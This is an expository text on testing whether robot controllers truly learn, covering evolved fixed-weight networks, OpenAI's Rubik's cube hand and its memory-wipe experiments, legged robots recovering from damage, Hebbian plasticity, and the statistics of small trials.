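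Weight change would be a poor test of improved behaviour. Blynel and Floreano point out that networks with changing weights do not necessarily retain what they acquire. They add that it is somewhat arbitrary whether a neuron's activity or the weight of its connection changes, because its effect on another neuron depends on the product of the two. A slow change in either can alter behaviour. In the best three-neuron circuit, one neuron's output closely followed the mouth neuron's in environment B and was nearly its mirror image in environment A, so the connection seemed to have changed sign although its weight was fixed.

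The mechanistic definition is still useful for locating what the robot has acquired, and therefore for identifying which reset should erase it. Researchers later cleared the internal state of a trained robot hand for this reason. The location also matters because activity is lost when the power goes off unless someone saves it, whereas stored weights survive.

A more serious objection to calling these robots learners is that evolution had already prepared both behaviours, and experience merely selected one. Phattanasri and colleagues accept that their agent chooses between only two sets of responses. They reply that many textbook cases of animal learning also involve few choices, and that three foods would already give eight sets. They ask how many would be enough. In *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*, Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer extended the approach to a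 task in which the network had to associate food with a temperature drawn from a continuous range.

The number of choices does not seem a good criterion for learning. But the objection does show that a robot can learn one kind of fact, such as which arm holds the reward, and still fail when something else changes, as in the failures in front of dark walls. Anyone who claims that a robot learns should therefore specify what it can learn.

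Phattanasri and colleagues suggest that learning may have no sharp boundary. They mention an evolved walking controller whose gait improved over its first few steps as the legs settled into a rhythm, and they ask whether that was learning. Under the definition used here, it was learned adaptation only if the benefit carried over when the robot started again with its legs in their original positions. The maze robot that turned left did show learned adaptation, of the in-context kind, because Blynel put it back at the start before each trial.

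### A controlled learning trial

The furry toy Furby, which went on sale in 1998, is a good example of improvement without learning. A new Furby spoke "Furbish", an invented language, and over time it used more and more English. It could not record speech. It came with a stock of English phrases, and its program introduced them gradually. An English-model Furby's use of English would have grown much like a child's, even in a home where everyone spoke Japanese. Many people nevertheless thought Furby was picking up words from its owners, and the US National Security Agency banned Furbies from its offices for fear that they would repeat what they heard.

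The graph is misleading because there is nothing to compare it with. Psychologists who study conditioning have developed controls for this problem. In one, the unpaired control, an animal receives the signal and the food but never together. In 1967 Robert Rescorla objected that such an animal may learn that the signal means no food is coming. He recommended presenting the two independently, so that they sometimes coincide by chance.

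Another method is yoking, which links each subject to a partner that receives the same events but cannot influence them. In an experiment by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, also from 1967, some dogs could end an electric shock by pressing a panel. Their yoked partners received shocks of the same length whatever they did. Later, in a different box, the yoked dogs often failed to escape shocks that they could have ended. Since both groups had received the same shocks, the difference between them must have come from whether their actions could end the shocks.

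Russell Church warned in 1964 that yoking can be misleading if the partners react differently to the same event. Experimenters can largely avoid this problem with robots by starting with identical copies of one controller. But the yoked copy may then drive the same route as its partner and be in the same arm when the reward signal arrives, so the experimenter has to make their movements differ.

For an invented trial in a T-maze, an experimenter makes 120 copies of a fixed-weight controller that usually turns right and divides them into three groups of 40. First, every copy makes one free choice with no reward, which gives a baseline. Then come six practice runs, in which a barrier closes one arm at random. The three groups practise as follows:

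- An experienced robot receives a reward signal whenever it enters the left arm.
- An inexperienced robot makes the same number of runs without any signal.
- A yoked robot receives a signal whenever its experienced partner does, but a separate coin toss decides which arm is open to it.

After practice, the experimenter removes the barrier and switches the signal off. Every robot makes another free choice, then a third after waiting ten minutes with its network running. Finally, the experimenter reverses the rule, so the right arm now produces the signal, and gives each robot six more practice runs and a last free choice. The robots keep their internal state throughout. The table shows how many robots in each group of 40 turn left.

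| Group | Before practice | After practice | After ten minutes | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 4 | 36 | 33 | 5 |
| Inexperienced | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Yoked | 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The share of experienced robots that turn left rises from 10% to 90%, a gain of 80 percentage points. Time, movement and warm motors can't explain this, because the inexperienced robots had all of those and did not change. The yoked robots gained 12.5 points, so the signals may have had a small effect by themselves. Subtracting that gain leaves

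(90% − 10%) − (20% − 7.5%) = 67.5 percentage points

for the link between the left arm and the signal. If that link made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 36 against 8 less than once in a million trials.

Suppose instead that 35 yoked robots had turned left after practice. The experienced group's curve would have looked the same, but the cause would have been a signal that switched the robots' preference from right to left wherever they were, much as Furby switched languages whatever its owners said.

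The delayed test has to come before the reversal because this controller turns right by default, so a robot that had forgotten its practice would turn right at the end, just like one that had learned the reversal. After ten minutes, 33 of the 40 experienced robots still turned left, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the drop to 5 turning left after the reversal, as long as the reversal practice takes less than ten minutes. The reversal also shows that the robots can follow a new rule, which they could not do if the circuit only had a one-way switch.

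The published experiments include some of these comparisons. In Blynel's corridor, the reward moved to the other end after three trials. One robot went to the old end, found nothing, turned round, and then went directly to the new end in the remaining trials. Phattanasri and colleagues tested reversals much more thoroughly, and their 50% limit for simpler strategies rules out an agent that merely reacts to reward. Neither experiment had a yoked group, which would have been most useful in the T-maze, where the timing of the reward depended on the arm.

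It is less certain that these robots could retain what they learned for long. The maze robot had to remember the correct arm only from one short trial to the next, and it found the reward again each time. Phattanasri and colleagues caution that a circuit may be able to hold some of its states for only a limited time.

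## OpenAI's robot hand: wiping the memory to see what was learned

The evolved networks that learned with fixed weights had a handful of neurons and mostly controlled simulated robots. In October 2019 the AI company OpenAI reported similar behaviour in a network with 1,024 memory units, which controlled a five-fingered robot hand holding a Rubik's cube. The network's weights stayed fixed while the hand worked, but the researchers suspected that the network was still learning about each cube. They tested this by erasing its memory in the middle of a task. The test is still a good model for judging such claims, though it has gaps.

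### What the hand learned and what a solver computed

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary program, the Kociemba solver, to calculate the sequence of turns. The network learned to carry out two operations: a flip, which brings a different face to the top, and a rotation, which turns the top face by 90 degrees. To turn any other face, the hand flipped the cube first. MIT Technology Review's headline, *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, could easily lead readers to think that the hand had worked out the puzzle.

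In the measured trials on the real hand, the researchers started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it by following a fixed list of turns. Scrambling is as hard for the fingers as solving, and it saved the team from preparing a correctly scrambled cube for each trial. The network would have followed a list of turns whether it solved the cube, scrambled it or achieved nothing.

Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of overstating its result, chiefly because an existing algorithm had worked out the solution. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), names Kociemba's algorithm, but the robot-learning researcher Irpan (2019) noticed that the accompanying video never mentions it. He wrote that the narration "leaves open interpretations that are stronger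 than the truth". Irpan did not think using the solver diminished the achievement, because it does not make the cube any easier to handle. Roboticists still divide the work between a solver and learned movements. In *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot*, Amiet, Sánchez-Blanco Repgen and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot that solved a cube 40 centimetres wide using learned foot movements, with Kociemba's solver choosing the turns.

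OpenAI's engineers also measured how the real hand's joints moved and adjusted the simulated hand to match. On a simplified cube, these corrections raised the real hand's average from 4.8 to 14.3 rotations.

### Ten trials on the real hand

The fixed list had 26 quarter turns, the most that any scrambled cube needs. The hand also had to flip the cube 17 times along the way, for a total of 43 steps. If the hand finished, it went on to reverse the list. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent more than 128 seconds on one step or completed 50 steps.

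In ten trials, the best policy completed 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5 steps. Six trials reached the halfway mark of 22 steps and two finished the list, which gives OpenAI's success rates of 60% and 20%. The 42-step trial ended one step short of the full list, and the 21-step trial ended one step short of halfway. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88% for the half scramble and from about 3% to 56% for the full one.

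During these trials, sensors inside a modified cube sent the angle of each face by Bluetooth, while cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation. When the team used only cameras, the success rates fell to 20% and 0%. Irpan found nothing in the announcement that made clear the 60% success rate depended on the sensors, and this bothered him more than the use of a solver.

The trials show that the policy had learned to handle a cube before it controlled the real hand, but not whether it was still learning while it controlled the hand.

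### Training in many simulated worlds

OpenAI trained the policy entirely in simulation, on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. No simulator reproduces a real hand exactly, so the team varied the physics. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8). The team also varied friction, mass and the delay before each movement.

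A program chose the ranges, using a procedure the team called automatic domain randomization. It started with a single world based on measurements of the real robot. It repeatedly set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and counted how many steps the policy completed there. After 240 results for that edge, it widened the range if the average was at least 20 steps and narrowed it if the average was 10 or fewer. The worlds therefore became more varied only as the policy learned to cope with them.

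This training transferred better to the real hand than training with ranges that people had chosen. On the simpler task of turning a solid block, a policy trained this way averaged 13.3 successes, while one given an equal amount of training with ranges chosen by people averaged 2.7.

Varied worlds can also make it useful for a policy to learn while it works. For example, a wheeled robot's steering might be wired normally or in reverse. If the robot responds only to its present heading, it will steer the wrong way under one of the two wirings. With a memory, it can turn once, detect which way it went and steer accordingly. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) makes this point mathematically, with sets of systems that no single memoryless linear controller can stabilise but one that uses recent history can.

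Akkaya and colleagues reasoned that a network of limited size could not store a separate solution for every world, so training should favour one that works out which world it is in. They call this form of in-context adaptation "emergent meta-learning" and define it narrowly as learning how the hand and cube respond to each action.

The team's earlier work on the block had already provided evidence that memory helped. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a policy with memory averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, while policies without memory averaged about 4.7. *MEM* (2026) makes a more recent comparison of this kind and reports that robots with memory try a different grasp height after a failure, while robots without it keep repeating the same attempt.

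However, memory can help a policy even when it isn't used for learning. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that memory can also help a policy infer velocity or contact from changing observations. OpenAI's policy received positions but no velocities, so it needed some memory just to tell which way the cube was moving.

### Wiping the memory

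The team predicted that if the policy was learning during use, flips would become faster over a trial, slow down after a disturbance and then speed up again. It also predicted that failures would be most common at the start and just after a disturbance. The paper presents the prediction and the results together, so readers can't check which came first, but the prediction follows directly from the reasoning behind the training.

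In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy made only flips, up to 50 per trial. (The team repeated the experiment with rotations and found much the same pattern.) After the tenth flip, and again after the thirtieth, the researchers applied one of three disturbances.

| Disturbance | What changed | What stayed the same | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped | The policy's internal state | The physics, the position of the hand and cube, the weights | Flips slowed, then sped up; almost no failures |
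| Physics resampled | Properties such as friction, mass and gravity | The position of the hand and cube, the internal state, the weights | Flips slowed, then sped up; more failures than after a wipe |
| Joint disabled | One joint, chosen at random, stopped moving | All other physics, the internal state, the weights | Failures jumped, then gradually declined |

In undisturbed trials, the time per flip fell from roughly 5.6 seconds for the first flip to about 4 seconds. The team had predicted this speedup, but a hand that learned nothing could also have become faster, because the simulator put the cube in a random position at the start of each trial, and after a few flips the cube was usually well positioned in the hand.

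A slowdown after resampling the physics also doesn't prove that the controller had learned anything about the previous cube, because even a controller that hadn't might be slower with a heavier or more slippery one.

Comparing flips before and after the memory wipe is decisive because only the memory changes. The cube keeps the same size, weight and position, and the network's weights stay the same. If the cube's position had been the only reason flips got faster, wiping the memory would have made no difference. Flips slowed down after the wipe, so some of the speed must have depended on the memory's contents. They sped up again as the memory refilled.

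The wipe also shows that the 1.6 seconds overstates how much the policy learned. Akkaya and colleagues report that the policy slowed down much less after a wipe than it had on the first flip, and they attribute the difference to the cube being in a better position. The experiment covered three of the four possible combinations of memory and position.

| | Cube placed at random | Cube already well placed |
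|---|---|---|
| Memory empty | First flip of a trial: about 5.6 seconds | Flip just after a wipe: in between |
| Memory filled | Not tested | Later undisturbed flips: about 4 seconds |

The difference between the rows in the right column is the benefit of memory, and the difference between the columns in the top row is the benefit of a good position. An experimenter could fill the empty cell by putting the cube back in a random position after ten flips and leaving the memory alone. This would also show whether the benefit of memory carries over to a fresh start, as it did in the later rope-swinging trials. The hand's experiment shows only that it carried over from one flip to the next.

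When a joint was disabled partway through a trial, the policy never quite performed as well as it did in trials where the same kind of fault had been there from the start. OpenAI's researchers suggest that old information may have become "locked in", or that the policy with the early fault had at least ten more flips to adapt. Wiping the memory when the joint failed would help to separate these explanations. If old information was getting in the way, a policy with an empty memory should adapt better than one whose memory still held information from when the joint worked.

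Wiping the memory erases everything in it, including information unrelated to learning about the cube. OpenAI could tell from patterns in the memory whether the hand was about to flip the cube or turn its top face. Losing that information, along with any trace of the cube's current movement, might slow the next flip even if the policy had learned nothing about the cube's size or weight. Replacing the memory with one from another trial, called state replacement, would be more selective if that trial was at the same stage of a flip but used a different-sized cube. Researchers have since used state replacement on robot arms.

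Wiping a memory can also do damage in itself. Zhao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *DRAM*, added a memory to a policy for a simulated robot arm. The policy succeeded in 99% of runs with the memory working, compared with 96% for the original policy without it. When the researchers cleared the memory every 8, 32 or 128 camera frames, success fell to between 73% and 76%. Clearing the memory thus lowered success by about 25 percentage points, though adding it had raised success by only three. The policy had evidently come to depend on an uninterrupted memory. OpenAI's wipes probably did less damage, since there were only two per trial and each left the policy in much the same situation as at the start of a trial, but the slowdown may still exaggerate how much the memory contributed.

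### Trials that drop out

Average flip times can fall during a trial even if the policy learns nothing. Suppose 1,000 trials run in easy worlds, where every flip takes 4 seconds and the hand never drops the cube, and 1,000 run in hard worlds, where every flip takes 8 seconds and 5% of attempts end the trial with a drop. The first successful flip takes about 6 seconds on average. By the fiftieth, only about 77 of the hard trials are still running, and the average has fallen to about 4.3 seconds. This apparent gain of 1.7 seconds is about as large as the one OpenAI reported, and it arises entirely because hard trials end early.

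Akkaya and colleagues avoided this survivorship effect by calculating flip times only from trials that reached 50 flips, so each curve followed the same trials throughout. In the invented example, the average for those trials stays at 4.3 seconds from the first flip to the last, and the false improvement disappears. The reported times therefore describe only trials that went well, but this hardly affects the comparison between wiped and undisturbed trials, since very few trials failed after a wipe.

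The paper's failure curves lack this protection, because a group chosen for never failing has no failures to plot. In the invented example, the failure rate falls from 2.5% on the first flip to under 0.4% on the fiftieth, again without any learning. The same effect could explain part of the recovery after a joint stops working. Trials that lost an important joint would fail quickly, leaving those that lost a joint the hand could do without. The paper interprets the declining failures as a sign that the policy was learning about its new limitation. Better evidence for this is that flip times also improved in the trials where a joint was disabled from the start.

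### Reading the memory with probes

Wiping the memory showed that it mattered but did not show what it contained. To find out, the team trained probes with one layer of 64 units to tell from the memory whether one property of the simulated world, such as the width of the cube, was above or below average. The team tested the probes in worlds that the probes had not been trained on.

Nobody had trained the policy to record the cube's size or mass. At the start of a trial, the probes were right about half the time, the same as guessing. As the hand worked, their accuracy rose to over 80% for size but stayed between 50% and 60% for mass.

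The researchers also measured how precisely a probe could read the size. They divided the range of widths into eight equal parts, each about 2 millimetres wide, and had the probe assign a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to each part. The remaining uncertainty, in bits, is

*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

If all eight parts are equally likely, *H* is 3 bits. It fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds, which is like narrowing the eight parts to about four. The first flip takes five to six seconds, so *H* falls at about the time that flips begin to speed up.

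The uncertainty then levelled off at about 2 bits. The team concludes that the policy stores only as much as it needs. That may be right, but the limit could also come from the probe or from the noise they added to the policy's sensor readings.

They explain the poor reading of mass in a similar way. The block policy tosses its block around, so weight matters for its task, and its memory contained more information about mass than that of the cube policy, which moves more deliberately. Alternatively, tossing an object may reveal more about its weight.

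Probes cannot show that a policy uses the information they detect. A hand holding a large cube has its fingertips further apart, and the policy receives the fingertip positions as input. If its memory kept a record of those positions, a probe could predict the cube's size from it, even if the size had no effect on what the hand did next. The paper does not report two useful controls, which would train the same probe on the recent sensor readings alone or on the memory of a network with random weights. If the probe did equally well in either case, its success would be little evidence of what the policy had learned.

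This is a practical problem, since *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that probes could almost perfectly identify the object a robot had been told to pick, even in policies that often went for the wrong one. Conversely, a small probe may fail to read information that the policy does use.

The wipe and the probes partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The wipe showed that something in the memory made flips faster, and the probes showed that the memory contained information about the cube that would help with flipping. In-context adaptation is the best explanation for both results, but neither test shows that information about the cube's size made the hand faster.

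### Back to the real hand

All of the wipes took place in simulation, so the results may not carry over to the real hand. The block policy trained with ranges that people had chosen averaged 42.5 successes out of a possible 50 in simulation, but only 2.7 on the real hand.

The team put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. According to the paper, the hand still managed several flips and rotations under every condition. But the researchers did not quantify the results, so the paper doesn't show whether flips slowed down when the glove went on and sped up later. A policy that tolerates a wide range of friction could cope with a glove without learning anything about it.

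OpenAI also says that the network was much more likely to fail during the first few flips and rotations, while it was still adapting to the physical world. The ten trials with the sensor-equipped cube do not show this. Only one ended within the first ten steps, while four ended between the 22nd and 25th steps. Every trial followed the same list of turns, which may have had a difficult stretch near the middle. Half of the trials that relied on cameras alone ended after only three or four completed steps, which fits the claim better, but errors in reading the cube's angles could have caused that.

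Wiping the memory on the real hand would be a more direct test, but a slow one. If flip times have a standard deviation of 3 seconds and a wipe adds half a second, an experiment would need about 565 wiped flips, and as many undisturbed ones, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one wipe every ten flips, and the real hand's average of about 6.5 seconds per flip, that would take roughly ten hours of flipping. The hand completed an average of 27 steps per trial, so those hours would be spread over many trials.

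The experimenter would also have to mix wiped and undisturbed flips at random, because the hardware changes over time. When OpenAI ran the 2018 block policy again on the updated hand in 2019, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0, although its weights had not changed.

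## Walking robots that recover from damage: robustness, memory or retraining

OpenAI's hand changed between experiments, but a walking robot's body can change suddenly, when a knee jams, a shin breaks off or somebody puts a heavy load on its back. Some robots stumble after such a change and then keep walking, and people who see this often conclude that the robot has learned to cope.

A walking robot can keep going after damage in several ways. Its controller may be robust, meaning that its training covered so many bodies and loads that one fixed way of responding also works for the damaged body. The controller may adapt in context, using the last few seconds of movement to infer how the body now responds. Or its weights may change, either on the robot or in a later training run.

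These explanations differ in when they predict the robot will walk well. The table assumes that the damage stays the same, that the wipe clears internal state but not the weights, and that the robot is switched off overnight.

| Explanation | First step after the damage | Ten seconds later | After a memory wipe | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad fixed controller | Copes about as well as it ever will | No better, once it has regained its balance | At most a brief stumble | Same as the first day |
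| In-context adaptation | Walks badly or falls | Walks better | Walks badly again, then recovers as before | Starts badly again, unless somebody saved the memory |
| Changed weights | Walks badly or falls | Better only if the weights change within seconds | Keeps the gain | Keeps the gain, if somebody saved the new weights |

A video usually shows only the first ten seconds or so after the damage. Even a fixed controller can seem to improve in that time, because a robot walks better once it has regained its balance than when it is about to fall.

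### A controller trained on 100,000 bodies

The robotics company Skild AI trained one of the best-known controllers of this kind in simulation, on about 100,000 robots with two or four legs, some of them with wheels (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025, *LocoFormer*). A program generated the robots by varying their joints, mass and centre of mass, without copying any robot on the market. Each robot had a random amount of practice time, in which it could fall and start again, before a final trial. The controller's memory carried over between trials and the reward covered all of them, so training favoured controllers that used early falls to do better later.

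The controller is a Transformer, a type of network that uses a record of earlier steps. It divides the record into segments of 128 steps, and each of its six layers can read the previous segment as well as the current one. Information can therefore move forward one segment per layer, so the memory can reach back 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps per second. On a real robot, the weights stay fixed and each layer reads only the last 255 steps directly, about five seconds, while older information reaches it only through the states in between.

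Eighteen seconds of memory may be enough for a robot to adapt to a missing shin, because every step provides new evidence of the damage. But the robot would have to adapt again the next day unless somebody had saved the memory.

Liu and colleagues tested the controller on simulated copies of ten real robots that it had not been trained on: five bipeds, three quadrupeds and two robots with wheels. Each ran in 1,000 environments with rough ground and widely varied physics. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the robot got towards a random goal.

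| Controller | Memory | Average of ten robots | TRON1 biped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | Up to about 18 seconds | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, five seconds of practice | Up to about 18 seconds | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GRU, an older type of network with memory | Recurrent activity | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer given details of the body | 64 steps, about 1.3 seconds | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Specialist trained on the robot being tested | Not compared | 0.99 | 1.00 |

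Most of the robots had little room to improve. TRON1, which has no ankle joints and is hard to balance, gained the most from practice. With 1,000 runs in each condition, a gap of 0.09 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The GRU has memory and was trained under the same conditions as LocoFormer, so its low score of 0.37 shows that the choice of network mattered. It doesn't measure the effect of removing memory. The Transformer with a short memory comes closer to testing that, but it also received information about the body that LocoFormer did not have. A cleaner comparison would shorten LocoFormer's memory and change nothing else.

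### What practice adds

The score of 0.96 may reflect adaptation as well as robustness. Those runs began with an empty memory, but it filled as the robot walked, so the controller could have adapted within the first few seconds. The gain from five seconds of practice is better evidence of in-context adaptation, because the weights were the same with and without the practice.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the test began. If the simulator returned the robot to its starting position after practice, only the memory carried over, and the runs without practice serve as the control. If the robot went straight from practice into the test, it may have started with its balance and rhythm already established. Liu and colleagues don't say which they did. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) addresses the same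 problem in robots that try gaits without a reset. Each gait changes the robot's pose, speed and contact with the ground, so the study also evaluates the final gait in a separate run.

Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the memory between trials and report no runs in which they cleared it after practice. Physical carry-over could therefore also explain the gain. Wiping the memory, as OpenAI did with its simulated hand, would test this, provided that the runs with and without the wipe restarted from the same position.

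In a harder test, the team doubled the range of physical variation used in training and gave generated robots different amounts of practice before six-second runs, with 50,000 runs for each setting. Robots of all four body types went longer without falling after more practice. A fixed controller that always started from the same position should have lasted equally long regardless of practice. The results therefore add evidence that the benefit grows with experience and extends beyond the training conditions, although longer practice also gives a robot more time to settle into a rhythm if nobody resets it.

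The team also examined the network's activity during 4,096 runs with four kinds of humanoid. The average activity of the second layer was similar for all four during the first second, but by five seconds it had separated into distinct clusters. Liu and colleagues interpret these as stable internal models of each body. The clusters show that information about the body accumulates over several seconds, but, as with OpenAI's probes, they do not show that the controller uses it.

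### Locked knees and shortened legs

The evidence from damaged real robots consists of single filmed cases, without success rates. In one, Liu and colleagues locked a knee of a four-legged Unitree Go2. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking after two or three seconds. In another, they cut off a robot's calves. It stepped in place for seven or eight seconds (elsewhere they say tens of seconds), then began swinging its thighs widely and moved off. The training set included neither kind of body.

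Robustness could explain the recovery from the locked knee fairly well, since a robot may need a few seconds to regain its balance. It is a less natural explanation for the recovery with shortened legs, because the robot repeated one ineffective movement for several seconds before changing to another. But an unstable gait can also turn into a better one by accident. If memory was responsible, clearing it once the robot was walking should make the robot go back to stepping in place for several seconds.

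The team also stood a quadruped on its hind legs, which have no ankles and touch the ground at a single point. It fell at first but walked stably on the third attempt. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) explains that engineers gave the controller the record of the previous trial before each new one. The robot may have succeeded by using this record or by luck. If it learned nothing and had a one-in-three chance on every attempt, it would succeed within three attempts 70% of the time. A fair test would compare many third attempts made with the earlier record to many made without it.

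Skild AI reports that a robot run by a controller trained only for that robot flipped over when its legs were shortened. Comparing that controller with LocoFormer does not separate the effects of robustness and memory, because LocoFormer had both broader training and a way to use long experience.

The *LocoFormer* project page (2025) lists sudden changes as a cause of failure. One reason is that each simulated robot kept the same body throughout its practice. When a leg breaks, the memory may still contain evidence about the intact leg. If this slows recovery, wiping the memory at the moment of damage should help.

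*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) makes a closer comparison, testing a real quadruped with and without a module that estimates the robot's physical properties. The researchers either restricted one leg to a tenth of its normal range of movement or added a 5-kilogram load. The robot failed early without the module, but stayed stable for longer and drifted less with it. This is good evidence that the estimates helped, as long as the policy tested without the module was also trained without it.

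A robot may need very little memory to cope with a fault. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a quadruped that can walk after a knee motor loses power. The researchers gave its policy the latest one, two, three, five or seven sets of sensor readings. Going from one to two improved performance the most, and adding more helped little. Two consecutive readings can show how a joint is moving, so the policy is closer to sensing the fault than to learning about it over several seconds.

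### Weights that change while a robot walks

Weights can also change during use without an engineer retraining the network. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, gave a simulated four-legged robot random weights at the start of every run. A fixed rule then changed each weight at every step:

Δ*w<sub>ij</sub>* = *η*(*A o<sub>i</sub>o<sub>j</sub>* + *B o<sub>i</sub>* + *C o<sub>j</sub>* + *D*)

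Here *o<sub>i</sub>* and *o<sub>j</sub>* are the activities of the two neurons that the weight connects. *A* sets the effect of both neurons being active together, *B* and *C* set the effect of each neuron alone, *D* is a constant term, and *η* sets how fast the weight changes. Rules of this kind are called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Evolution set these five numbers for each of the network's 12,288 connections, or 61,440 in all. The robot received no reward signal while it walked.

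The researchers evolved the networks on an intact robot and one with a damaged right front leg, then tested them with damage to the left front leg, which evolution had not included. Over 100 runs, the Hebbian network covered an average distance of 471 units, against 68 for a network with fixed evolved weights. On the two familiar bodies, the fixed network did better, with 1,604 against 1,205 units on the intact robot and 1,431 against 1,132 on the damaged one.

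The Hebbian network therefore coped much better with the new damage, but it travelled less than half as far as it did on an intact body. These figures are for the best networks from one evolutionary run. Najarro and Risi found that performance on the new damage varied widely between Hebbian networks, so the rule did not guarantee recovery.

To test what the weight changes did, they stopped them partway through a run. After 30 to 80 steps, the weights were good enough to keep the robot walking without further changes. In another test they set a third of the weights to zero for one step, and the rule restored a working pattern within a few steps. These results are strong evidence that the rule builds a walking controller from random weights, but weaker evidence that the weights adapt to a particular injury. An experimenter could test for such adaptation by freezing weights formed in an intact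 body and moving them to a damaged one. If they worked as well as weights formed in the damaged body, the rule would have produced one robust controller rather than a separate adaptation to each body.

A graph of changing weights is not enough to show learning, because the changes may also be part of the movement itself. Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, studied a simulated two-legged runner whose weights rose and fell in time with its gait. When they paused the updates, the runner could no longer move properly. The changing weights helped to generate the rhythm, much as a recurrent network's activity can. When the researchers made the updates slower and averaged the neurons' activity over time, the weights settled and pausing the updates had little effect.

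Dittrich and colleagues also repeated the damage test with a simulated quadruped. A fixed policy trained by reinforcement learning did better than the Hebbian networks on the leg injuries used in training, but worse on new ones. The two kinds of controller also differed in how and how much they were trained, so plasticity may not account for the whole difference.

Hebbian controllers also work on real robots. In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) used simulation to evolve one for a gecko-like robot. The real robot walked at about 12 centimetres per second, at about 5 with all the joints of one leg locked, and at about 4 with both front legs locked. But the team reports no fixed-weight controller on the damaged robot, so its ability to keep walking could come from a robust gait, in which the working legs push the body along, rather than from changes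 in its weights.

### Retraining with data from the damaged robot

Engineers can also retrain a policy on data from the changed robot. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026), researchers attached weight plates to the two left calves of a Go2 and let a program update its policy on board for four minutes. They found that the update could improve how well the robot followed commanded speeds. Huang and colleagues recommend restoring the old policy parameters as a control. If the robot still walked better after this, warmer motors or a shifted plate might be responsible.

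Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, retrained a real TRON 1, the same model of biped that gained most from practice in the LocoFormer simulations. They tested the robot, which weighs about 19 kilograms, with a 15-kilogram load and, separately, on an oiled surface. The original policy had trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms and on less slippery ground.

For each condition, the team collected about 30 minutes of walking data from the real robot, using 20 different policies. They used the data to adjust a neural network that predicts how the robot will move, then trained the walking policy using the network's predictions. The variety of policies mattered because, with data from a single policy, the network could predict steady walking for another policy that fell immediately in a full simulator.

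Before the hardware trials, the team compared several approaches in simulation. The success rates below are averages over three training runs, each tested on 100 ten-second stretches of walking.

| Policy | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, narrow training | 3% | 54% |
| Fixed, broad training that covered both conditions | 0% | 0% |
| Broad training plus recent history | 70% | 95% |
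| Trained in a simulator with estimated load and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Retrained in the learned model | 97% | 99% |

The 0% for broad training is weaker evidence against robustness than it looks, because that policy did stay stable. It walked in a deep crouch, on its knees under the load, and Dai and colleagues counted this as failure because they wanted upright walking. Someone who only needed the robot to keep moving might have counted it as a success.

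The policy with recent history is the closest to in-context adaptation, but its results under the load had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across training runs. The policy trained on estimated properties had access to the same real or simulated data as the retrained policy, but on the slippery floor the friction estimate was 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. Data from the changed robot therefore did not always help.

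On the real robot, Dai and colleagues ran the original and retrained policies five times in each condition. The original failed every trial, while the retrained policy succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on the oil. Both policies use a short history of sensor readings, so that history was not enough for the original to succeed. The improvement is in saved weights, so it should survive a memory wipe and a night without power.

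This is learned adaptation in the broad sense used here, although the robot did not retrain itself. Another useful control would be to give the original policy the same amount of additional training on data from an unloaded robot. If it then carried the load as well as the retrained policy, the improvement would be due to further training rather than to the loaded robot's experience.

### How much five trials can establish

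Four successes in five trials give an observed success rate of 80%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to 99.5%. Four or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and four or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit. Five successes in five trials give an interval from 48% to 100%.

The original policy's zero successes in five give an interval from 0% to 52%, which overlaps with the one for four in five. This does not mean that the two policies could easily be equally good. Fisher's exact test compares them directly. Suppose that retraining had made no difference and that the ten trials were bound to include four successes. There are 210 ways to choose which four trials succeed. In five of them, all four successes belong to the retrained policy, and in another five they all belong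 to the original. The chance of a split this extreme in either direction is

*p* = (5 + 5) / 210 ≈ 0.048

For zero against five on the oil, the same calculation gives 2/252, or about 0.008. Researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. Both comparisons are below that threshold, but the first would have been above it if a single trial had gone differently. Under the load, *p* would have been 0.17 if the retrained policy had fallen once more, or 0.21 if the original had succeeded once.

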